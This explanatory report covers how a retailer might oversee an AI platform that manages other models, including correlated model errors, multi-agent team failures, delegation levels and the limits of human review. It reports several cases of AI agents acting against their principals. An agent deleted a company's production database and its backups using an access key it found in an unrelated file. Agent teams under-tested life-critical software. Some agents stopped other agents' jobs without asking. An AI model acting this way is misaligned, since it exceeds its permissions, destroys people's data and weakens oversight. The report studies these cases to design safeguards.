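If the platform applies the cost rule to 12 language-model jobs one at a time, it may choose the same model for all 12. Each choice is correct by that rule, but one outage, or one government order like that of June 2026, could then stop all 12 jobs. A second supplier reduces this risk only if it is independent of the first. Ford described a company that stores its data with two providers, both of which secretly depend on the same network operator. Two AI vendors that rent servers in the same cloud region have the same weakness.

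Models from separate suppliers can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when different companies had built them.

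This weakens the usual remedy of asking several models and taking a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences on which 100 people had already voted. If the average correlation between the models' errors is φ, then k models are worth this many independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With a measured error correlation (φ) of 0.39, the nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to fewer than three. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single model.

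The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations. A router or vote that picks one of the models' answers cannot be right on those problems. The 5.2% estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems.

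For a company that uses one model to check another, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that both models accept:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In one set of tests, which read the models' judgments from their internal activity, ρ averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If the retailer's assistant and its checker each accept 10% of false statements about refunds, both accept 4.2% of them when they come from the same family and 3.3% when they don't. With a checker from the same family that accepts only 5%, the figure falls to 2.9%, assuming the same correlation. A more accurate checker can therefore reduce shared errors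 more than one from a different family. In the researchers' measurements, pairing models from different families changed shared errors by less than one percentage point and did not always reduce them.

Variety helps in some kinds of work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. The benefit depended mostly on which models the researchers combined.

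Models that receive the same information can also fail together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated markets in which language models traded a single asset. When the models had accurate information, adding more of them brought the price closer to the asset's true value. When every trader read the same false commentary, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level in a market of random traders.

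In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same warning all avoided the emptier road. More than half of the 240 human participants averaged under 60 minutes, but no agent did. The retailer would have the same problem if a status page reported that one vendor was slow and all 12 jobs moved to another vendor at the same time, overloading it.

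Giving agents different inputs can reduce the shared capacity they waste. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents shared two services that could together complete eight jobs. Groups lost less of this capacity when each agent received its own random number than when all nine received the same one. The platform could do something similar by giving each job a random delay before it switches.

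### Why teams of agents act less safely

A retailer might have separate agents select, release and retrain its models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested whether dividing work among agents makes them less careful. It compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents built software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, catching 95% means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to miss. In another task, they built a news recommender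 and had to balance limiting misinformation against gaining views. In ten others, they wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught, team compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 point lower |

On the recommender, Mythos Preview's gap was 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A model's result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team of the same models will behave on another.

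The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, so they noticed fewer missed patients, and when they did notice, they were less likely to fix the fault. A single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on average across the models. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviour explained less of the gap on the recommender, and did so consistently only for Opus 4.7. The language model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's final score, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

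Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, whether the programmers reviewed each other's work or the manager reviewed all of it, even when the reviewers' instructions stressed safety. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not work either. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became the safety lead, with permission to change any file. This brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent on almost every model, though Opus 4.6 stayed 8 points behind on the recommender. The written requirements seem to have worked by making the agents more cautious, since they hardly changed how often the agents tested the software.

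The study tested only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice between safety and cost as the right one. A retailer could reasonably choose differently, but it should make that choice itself rather than let the result depend on how many agents share the work. A safety lead that can change everything can also do more damage than any other agent on the team.

### Agents that compete for a shared resource

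The nine agents in that study shared a goal, but in a business, agents often work for different people who want the same resource. For example, the teams behind the retailer's 40 models all want to retrain them on the same servers overnight. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everybody with teams in which each person had their own agent. The agents in the table could send each other messages or comments.

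| Shared resource and measure of success | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Full clinic calendar, with details spread over several calls: urgent patient seen and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

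In the fourth setting, a shared food order or group booking, the single agent met one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

When teams of agents shared a computing budget, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to 16. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without asking about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a platform that selected agents only by total value would encourage it. When agents placed group orders, an agent often completed the purchase before reading the message that contained the request.

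Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy for each setting, but none that worked in all of them. In the computing-budget setting, adding a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value improved results, and teams of four and eight with such a lead beat the single agent. In the group orders, letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference. The best simple fix was a software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this rule, 73% of Opus 5's failed orders succeeded, compared with 46% when they were just run again. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from about 71% to 95%, but letting the agents send messages made its results worse.

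The retailer should therefore use one scheduler for the overnight retraining, with a list of priorities set by the business, rather than 40 agents that negotiate. The list takes work to maintain, since somebody has to decide whether a better fraud model matters more than a better forecast.

### Countermeasures and their costs

The simplest precaution is to change only one model at a time in any group of connected models, so that the platform can trace a problem to a single change and roll it back. This is slow. If each change in a group of eight models needs a nine-day comparison, a full round takes 72 days and each model can change about five times a year. Models with no connection to the group can change in parallel, if the register lists the connections correctly.

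The platform can instead test two changes at once by dividing customers among the four combinations of old and new versions. Detecting interference between the changes takes about four times as much traffic as detecting an effect of the same size from one change, so the nine-day comparison would take more than a month.

Limits on the rate of change keep controllers from overreacting, but they can also slow useful changes. If each of the two queue controllers could correct at most 60% of a gap a day, together they would settle as quickly as one controller does now. If only one were working, 40% of the gap would be left after a day. A limit on switching suppliers delays savings. If 12 jobs would each save $100 a day with a new vendor, moving two a week instead of all 12 at once would give up $21,000.

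The limit needs to be looser in an emergency, because a vendor that has shut down can't handle half the traffic. But AWS's failover was an emergency measure, and it removed servers that were working. The platform could require a second, independent sign that a vendor has failed before moving every job away from that vendor.

A test of the whole chain would have caught the retailer's ordering mistake. In such a test, the platform replays last month's sales through the new forecast and the ordering model, then compares the stock they would have ordered with what customers wanted. It should run the test before and after retraining the ordering model, since retraining can leave the problem in place or make it worse. Eight connected models with two versions each make 256 combinations, so the retailer can realistically test only the one it plans to release and those it might return to.

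The company can also keep the old forecast running for the ordering model until somebody has tested the new one. Sculley and colleagues recommend freezing versions this way, but point out that a frozen version goes out of date and that the company has to maintain both forecasts.

Splitting jobs between two vendors makes outages smaller but more frequent. Suppose staff can cover for six failed jobs at a cost of $15,000, but losing all 12 would cost $80,000, and each vendor has a 1% chance of an outage in any month. With one vendor, the expected loss is $800 a month. With six jobs at each of two independent vendors, it is about $305. The second vendor is worth having if its higher prices and the extra prompts and tests add less than about $495 a month. If the cost of an outage rose in proportion to the number of jobs, splitting them would save nothing.

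These figures cover only outages. To catch mistakes that both vendors' models make, the retailer needs a different kind of check, such as a script that compares promised refunds with records in the order system.

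## Which decisions can be delegated

Human review is one of the more expensive safeguards described so far. If each of the retailer's 40 models needs five decisions a week, and reviewing each decision costs $150 in staff time and delay, reviewing them all costs $30,000 a week. The retailer therefore has to choose which decisions the platform may make alone.

### Five tests

Five questions help to sort the decisions:

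1. Can the company undo it?
2. How large is the blast radius?
3. How soon would an error show?
4. Can somebody check the result without relying on the platform?
5. Does it change the goal, or only the means of reaching it?

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether the company can undo an action depends on the tool and on how difficult or expensive it would be to reverse, not on who authorised it. For example, a manager's approval of a deletion does not make the file recoverable.

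The platform can partly limit how much a bad decision affects, for example by moving 5% of traffic instead of all of it. The delay before an error shows is harder to change. A crash shows in seconds, a wrong delivery date in a few days and a fraudulent order in about six weeks. Until the error shows, a rollback is of little use because nobody knows there is anything to reverse.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that automated checking suits results that are easy to verify, while open-ended work needs a trusted worker or expensive supervision. The check has to be independent of the platform, because a corrupt data table can distort both the platform's choice and the score it calculates for that choice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* doesn't count a second language model as a check until somebody has measured how often the two models miss the same faults.

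Even a new reward is only a new means to the same end if the business metric used to judge the result stays fixed, as it does at YouTube. Changing the metric is different because every automated check compares a result with a stated requirement, so none of them can detect a mistake in the requirement.

### When a review is worth its cost

The retailer should require a review when the expected loss that the review would prevent exceeds its cost:

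chance of an error × harm × share of errors the reviewer catches > cost of the review

Suppose the platform wants to move 5% of the chat assistant's traffic to a version that has passed its release gate. There is a 2% chance that this is a mistake, a mistake does $1,000 of harm an hour, and reversing it takes half an hour. The expected loss is

0.02 × $1,000 × 0.5 = $10

so even a perfect reviewer would not be worth $150. Now suppose the platform wants to delete the only copy of a model. The chance of a mistake is only 0.1%, but the harm is $2 million:

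0.001 × $2,000,000 = $2,000

A reviewer who catches more than 7.5% of such mistakes is worth the money. Both answers hold even if the estimated chance of an error is off by a factor of ten.

A single confidence threshold would get both cases wrong. If the platform asked a person whenever it was less than 99% sure, it would send the traffic move to review and delete the model without asking. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves the general point for software that reads financial documents. Review has the lower expected cost only if

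q < 1 − r − c/L

where q is the chance that the result is right without review, r is the chance that an error remains after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. For the traffic move, c/L is 150/500, or 0.3, so review would pay only if the platform were right less than 70% of the time.

The expected loss is $10 only if an error is noticed immediately. If it takes eight hours to notice, the expected loss rises to $170, and a reviewer who catches nine in ten mistakes saves just enough to cover the cost of their time. Faster monitoring can therefore replace some reviews.

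The rule also treats each decision separately, although one unreviewed change may build on another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm per action rise with a, the share of actions that go unreviewed:

cost per action = (1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + βa)

Here c is the cost of one review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action on its own, and β measures how strongly errors spread. The cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is a = (c − h) / (2βh), if that lies between 0 and 1. In one example, a review costs $150 and h is a third of that. The best policy then reviews about a fifth of actions and costs about $111 per action, against $114 with no review. Spot checks on small decisions prevent only slightly more harm than they cost, but the retailer also learns from them how often the platform is wrong.

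### Four levels and a table of decisions

The retailer can give the platform one of four levels of authority over each kind of decision:

- Act: the platform carries out the decision and logs it.
- Act and report: the platform carries it out within set limits and tells a named person, who can reverse it.
- Propose: the platform prepares the change and waits for a person's approval.
- Leave to people: a person decides, and the platform has no credentials that would let it make the change.

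AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers for agents, called autonomous, notify and approve. It assigns each action to a tier by impact and reversibility, and advises companies to enforce the tiers with software that blocks forbidden actions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still need approval to act.

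| Decision | Can be undone | Blast radius | Error shows | Independent check | Goal or means | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route one question to a model | No, but the customer can ask again | One customer | Within a day | Order system | Means | Act |
| Move 5% of chat traffic to a tested version | Yes, in half an hour | One customer in 20 | Minutes, for gross faults | Order system | Means | Act |
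| Train a new design offline | Yes | The computing budget | Hours | Held-out data the agent can't edit | Means | Act |
| Roll a model back | Yes | All its users | Minutes to hours | Error logs, order system | Means | Act and report |
| Retrain and release the delivery-date model | Yes | All delivery estimates | Days | Actual delivery dates | Means | Act and report |
| Switch a job to a replacement approved in advance | Yes | All users of that job | Hours | Tests the retailer owns | Means | Act and report |
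| Release a new chat assistant to everyone | Traffic yes, refunds no | All customers who chat | Hours to months | Partial | Means | Propose |
| Retrain and release the fraud model | Traffic yes, shipped orders no | Every order | Six weeks | Disputes, late and incomplete | Means | Propose |
| Delete the only copy of a model | No | Every system that may need it | When somebody needs it | None afterwards | Means | Propose |
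| Change a model's reward | Model yes, effects on customers no | All its users | Weeks, or never | Business metrics, if they stay fixed | The model's goal | Propose |
| Change a business metric or a release gate | Yes | Every later decision | Perhaps never | None | Goal | Leave to people |
| Widen the platform's own permissions | Yes, but not what it did with them | Everything the permission reaches | Perhaps never | Access logs | The limits on both | Leave to people |
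| Weaken the monitoring of the platform | Yes | All 40 models | Perhaps never | None | The limits on both | Leave to people |

Some decisions are left to people, even though they are technically easy to undo, because they change how the company would find out about errors in everything else. If the platform removes an alarm, for example, the company also loses the evidence that the alarm was needed. Changes that tighten oversight are safe to delegate, so the platform may add an alarm or give up a permission without asking. Where the law requires a person's involvement, the law overrides the table.

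Others would delegate some of these decisions differently. Meta and LinkedIn leave live tests to people, while YouTube's agents start them on their own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reserves for people every decision to retrain or replace a model, because an attacker may have influenced the training data. That rule suits security software and the fraud model, which fraudsters try to mislead. For the delivery-date model, it would mostly add delay, because few people gain from corrupting the records of when parcels arrived.

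### A slow harm that no metric captures

Suppose a new chat assistant answers politely and correctly but rarely mentions that customers may be entitled to a refund. Chats get shorter, refunds fall and ratings hold steady. The change is an improvement by the platform's metrics, so its expected loss under the review rule is zero. A year later, a consumer group discovers the harm by comparing what customers received with what the shop owed them.

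The formula fails here because it needs a figure for the harm, which nobody has measured. The retailer would do better to ask what observation would reveal a mistake. If nobody can name one, the error rate is unknown rather than low, and the platform should propose the change instead of making it. To avoid reviewing every change, the retailer can apply this test only to models that interact with customers or make decisions about them.

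A reviewer may miss such a harm too. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI told its testers to focus on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some still noticed that something was wrong. For the chat assistant, the retailer could ask a reviewer to pose as a customer with a valid claim and see whether the assistant mentions it.

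### When waiting is the greater risk

At two in the morning, an alarm indicates that the shop's chat assistant may be approving false refunds worth $6,000 an hour. Waking an engineer takes 40 minutes, during which the shop loses $4,000 if the alarm is right. Switching off the refund tool for those 40 minutes costs about $300 because it delays and annoys customers. Switching it off immediately is cheaper than waiting for the engineer if the chance that the alarm is right exceeds 300/4,000, or 7.5%.

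A person can decide in advance which actions a machine may take. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) notes that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual actions. It proposes that software should act within an approved set of actions, ask at the edge of the set, and escalate or abstain beyond it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would limit the set to actions that the company can reverse within a tolerable time. The machine may not take an action outside the set without approval, even if the action can't wait. This is strict, and sometimes a loss will continue until somebody responds.

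When nobody answers a request for review, AWS advises passing it to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. The retailer has to choose that default for each action. The default is to keep the current system when a new release is awaiting approval, and to stop paying refunds that look suspicious.

Emergency permission should cover one named action and no other changes made alongside it. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was rushing to protect its customers from a serious flaw in a widely used web framework. During the rollout it also switched off an internal testing tool, and that change went to the whole network at once, according to Cyber Daily. It triggered an old bug, and Cloudflare failed to serve traffic for 28% of the applications behind its network. Protecting customers was urgent, but switching off the tool across the whole network was a separate decision that could cause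 much wider disruption.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose the platform is allowed to replace a model with a cheaper one that is at most 0.2 percentage points less accurate. After ten replacements, the model may be two percentage points less accurate than the original, even though each replacement followed the rule.

Drug regulators use the term bio-creep for the decline that builds up when they approve a series of products, each slightly worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. The software had two scores, the share of sick patients it identified and the share of healthy ones it cleared, and a new version could be approved if it was no more than five points worse on either. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25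 points better on the other, with the score that got worse alternating between versions. If a regulator approves eight such updates in a row, the software ends up five points worse on both.

A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version consistently allowed this decline. Comparing only with the original also worked poorly, because a model that had improved could then lose all its gains. Comparing each update with every version approved so far controlled the decline without blocking many real improvements. This method assumes that the data stay fairly stable, so when customers' behaviour drifts, the platform has to score the old versions again on recent data.

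Changes to many models at once can also add up to more risk than a company can tolerate, even if each change is acceptable on its own. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a day. A price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at the same time. Every purchase passed its own check, but together the agents exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents and the same tolerance, the factor was 48.

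The proposed remedy is a shared budget. Before an agent acts, software outside its control estimates the permanent loss the action could cause, set high enough that the true loss should exceed it only 5% of the time. The software reserves that amount, or refuses the action if the total would pass the limit. In the main simulation, losses stayed within the budget in every run. A circuit breaker, which stops the fleet once losses reach the limit, allowed 2.2 times the tolerated loss when its information arrived late, because the agents had already committed the money. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a related design that charges each action against a reserve of capital and downgrades or escalates actions the reserve can't cover.

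The budget blocks useful work too. It allowed only 14% of the purchases in the rush, and ordinary orders then had to wait until it was renewed. It also depends on correct prices. When the software charged half the right amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. They exceeded it in 59% when the event that set off the rush also made the money harder to recover.

The retailer's platform needs a cap on what the company would lose if every change still under test failed together, as well as a limit on expected loss, because expected loss doesn't show the danger of a shared fault. Suppose the platform moves 5% of traffic on all 40 models to versions built on one new vendor model. The expected loss is 40 × $10 = $400, whether or not the failures are linked. If the versions fail independently, probably no more than one will fail, losing $500. If they share a fault, there is a 2% chance of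 losing $20,000 at once. A cap of $5,000 would allow ten such moves at a time.

Permissions can combine to allow something that none of them allows alone. For example, a platform with permission to read customers' orders, write training files and send those files to a vendor can export customers' data by doing the three in order. Tomašev and colleagues suggest writing permissions as code, so that a company can check their combined effect before granting them. If a person approves the last step, the approval request must include the earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment in which most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from simply showing reviewers the earlier steps.

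### The case for wider delegation

Most reviews of small decisions waste money. If the retailer's 200 weekly decisions risk $10 each, the company spends $30,000 a week on reviews to prevent at most $2,000 of harm. Reviewers also delay the work. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of the time idle, waiting for human input (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). As a company automates more of the work, its people account for a larger share of the time the work still takes.

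Software can do well without people when somebody can check the results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites the final of a 2025 contest in which the organiser, the US defence research agency DARPA, banned human help. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

Delegation can also make decisions more consistent. A coded rule applies the same threshold every time, while a tired reviewer may not. Agents are less consistent than fixed rules and statistical procedures.

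The case for delegation is strongest for models that nobody looks after, because without the platform nobody would make decisions about them at all. If a company insists on human approval for changes to such a model, it may never improve the model. Suppose a neglected model costs a retailer $2,000 a week in avoidable errors. A platform that prevents half of that loss and makes one $10,000 mistake a year still saves the retailer $42,000 a year.

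### The case against

These calculations need error rates that the retailer usually doesn't have. If the platform makes 300 decisions of one kind without a mistake, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 1%. For the deletion, a review that catches every mistake is worth its cost unless the chance of a mistake is below $150/$2,000,000, or 0.0075%. The retailer would need to see about 40,000 deletions without an error to show that the rate is that low, and a company with 40 models will never make that many.

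A system with a good record can still cause one very large loss. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a car rental platform, along with its backups. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access key, and found one in an unrelated file. The company's founder was still restoring service 30 hours later. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar loss caused by an agent with access to a production server.

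Expected value understates such losses. A 0.1% chance of losing $2 million has the same expected value as a certain loss of $2,000, but a company with $1 million in the bank would survive only the $2,000 loss. The PocketOS case also shows the limits of the decision table. Nobody had delegated the decision to delete the database, and the agent could delete it only because it had access to a key with broad permissions. Narrower credentials would have prevented the deletion and cost less than a reviewer.

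People who stop making decisions also lose the ability to make them, which the retailer needs when the platform fails or a case arises that nobody planned for. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends reserving a share of decisions for people, which maintains their skills and also produces training data. If staff handled one in 20 of the retailer's 200 weekly decisions, at $150 each, this would cost $1,500 a week.

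Companies that build AI delegate more than most, but they still keep the largest decisions. Pistillo and colleagues found that people there set the overall direction and approve steps that are hard to reverse, such as deploying a model. People review less than 0.01% of what the agents do. Delegation is increasing quickly. The share of Anthropic's research and development work led by its model Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Pistillo and colleagues warn that competition may push companies to delegate the final approvals as well, although flawed judgement is harder to spot in a high-level decision than in a narrow task. A retailer faces the same pressure with smaller stakes, because each remaining approval seems to be what is delaying the work.

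The argument for delegation is strongest for small, frequent decisions with quick feedback, while the argument against it is strongest for rare decisions that risk large losses. The two arguments conflict mainly over decisions such as releasing a new chat assistant to all users, which happen often enough to make review a burden but can still do expensive harm.

### Evidence for moving a decision up a level

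Under *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, a system starts as unproven at each type of task, whatever its general abilities, and gains autonomy only through evidence gathered at lower levels. For the chat assistant, the platform would first propose releases and people would decide on them, while the retailer recorded how each proposal turned out.

The review rule determines how much evidence is needed to delegate a decision. Suppose a bad release costs $5,000, a review costs $150, and reviewers catch 60% of bad proposals. Review saves an average of $3,000 per bad proposal, so it pays for itself if more than 5% of proposals are bad. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the platform needs 59 sound proposals in a row, which takes more than 13 months at one a week. If one proposal is bad, it needs 93 in total.

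The platform's record should count outcomes, measured once the slow metrics have arrived, rather than how often people agreed with it, because a reviewer who approves everything would produce perfect agreement. The count should restart when the platform's own language model changes, because the earlier record describes the old model. Promotion can be gradual, so the platform could, for example, release minor prompt edits on its own before it is allowed to release new models. Tomašev and colleagues propose this kind of graduated authority, in which the cap on the value of what an agent may do rises as its record grows, and the agent automatically loses access if its reputation drops suddenly.

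For rare decisions, the retailer can make the decision reversible instead of waiting for the platform to build a track record. If deleted models stay recoverable for 90 days, and staff notice 95% of wrong deletions in that time, the expected loss from a deletion falls from $2,000 to $100. That is less than the cost of a review, so the platform could delete models without prior review and report each deletion. The power to shorten the 90-day period would have to stay with people.

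## Oversight of a platform that manages other AI

Even if the retailer lets its platform act alone on half of its 200 weekly decisions, people still have to approve the other 100. At 30 minutes each, that takes 50 hours a week, which is more than one full-time job. If the data team can spare only ten hours, each decision gets six minutes. That may be enough time to read the platform's summary, but not to open the test results, look at some of the failed answers and find out which other systems use the model.

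The work also arrives unevenly. When a vendor announces a retirement date for a language model, the platform might propose changes to 12 managed models on the same day, and reviewing those alone would take six hours. Either the proposals wait or a reviewer approves them too quickly.

### What reviewers approve

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, leads to two kinds of error, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. The retailer's reviewers could make both, by approving a bad release or by overlooking a broken model that the platform had reported as healthy.

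Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests to take an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue.

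The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also making the case for replacing these requests with an automated check. But reports of real incidents with AI agents suggest a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 such reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases, the user had switched to automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear how it would affect the user's files.

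Better requests from an agent help the people who decide on them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
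| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, combined into one statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The most detailed requests cut unsafe approvals by more than half, although the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. People took twice as long to review these requests as the short descriptions, and still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe ones.

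Paying reviewers for accuracy may not help. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of those that broke the rules about which figures count. Everyone saw the same ten tables, so the rate for each kind of error rests on very few examples. Still, the retailer's reviewers would probably notice a mistyped accuracy score more readily than a test set that leaves out Dutch questions.

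Some participants had to enter a correction whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The retailer's approval form should therefore make rejecting a change as easy as approving it.

People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the procedures known to reduce over-reliance. For its most important decisions, the retailer could have reviewers read the test results and record their own choice before seeing the platform's recommendation.

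The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The retailer therefore has to measure how well its own reviewers catch faults. It could plant two faulty proposals a month among the real ones, blocked from taking effect. After a year it would have 24 results, enough to tell whether its reviewers catch most faults or hardly any.

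### A company that reviewed less

If reviewers catch so little, a company might lose little by reviewing less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

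Output per developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

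The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly after the company reduced human review. It should have risen if reviewers had been stopping many bad changes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence that a company can skip human review for many routine changes without a sudden drop in quality.

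The study is weaker evidence about slow or hidden harm. He and colleagues warn that reverts and quick fixes miss some defects and incidents, and are a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain. AI review expanded as human review shrank, so the study doesn't show what happens without any review. Although the share of changes reverted was stable, the number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, and customers are affected by the number of faulty changes rather than their share.

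Human attention to code has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of code, including code with no sign of AI use.

### Limits, exceptions and random audits

Ten hours a week is enough for 20 thorough reviews. The retailer can reduce the number it needs by having a person decide in advance what the platform may never do and having software enforce those limits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, also suggests forbidding some actions. Anthropic designed the automated check in Claude Code never to approve sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination, and customers can add their own bans. After three blocked actions in a row, or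 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

People seem to pay more attention to general decisions than to single actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission. Some of them probably reject safe plans because they want something else, but even they must have thought about the plan. The retailer could have the platform submit a weekly plan, including for example which models it intends to replace and why, and spend half an hour reviewing it. However, limits and plans cover only problems that somebody has foreseen.

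In review by exception, people examine only the cases that software flags. AI News reports that OpenAI used a language model to screen tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over about five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts that went to people, and many of those came from deliberate tests. If each review took 30 minutes, people would need 500 hours to review 1,000 conversations and five million hours to review even ten million runs.

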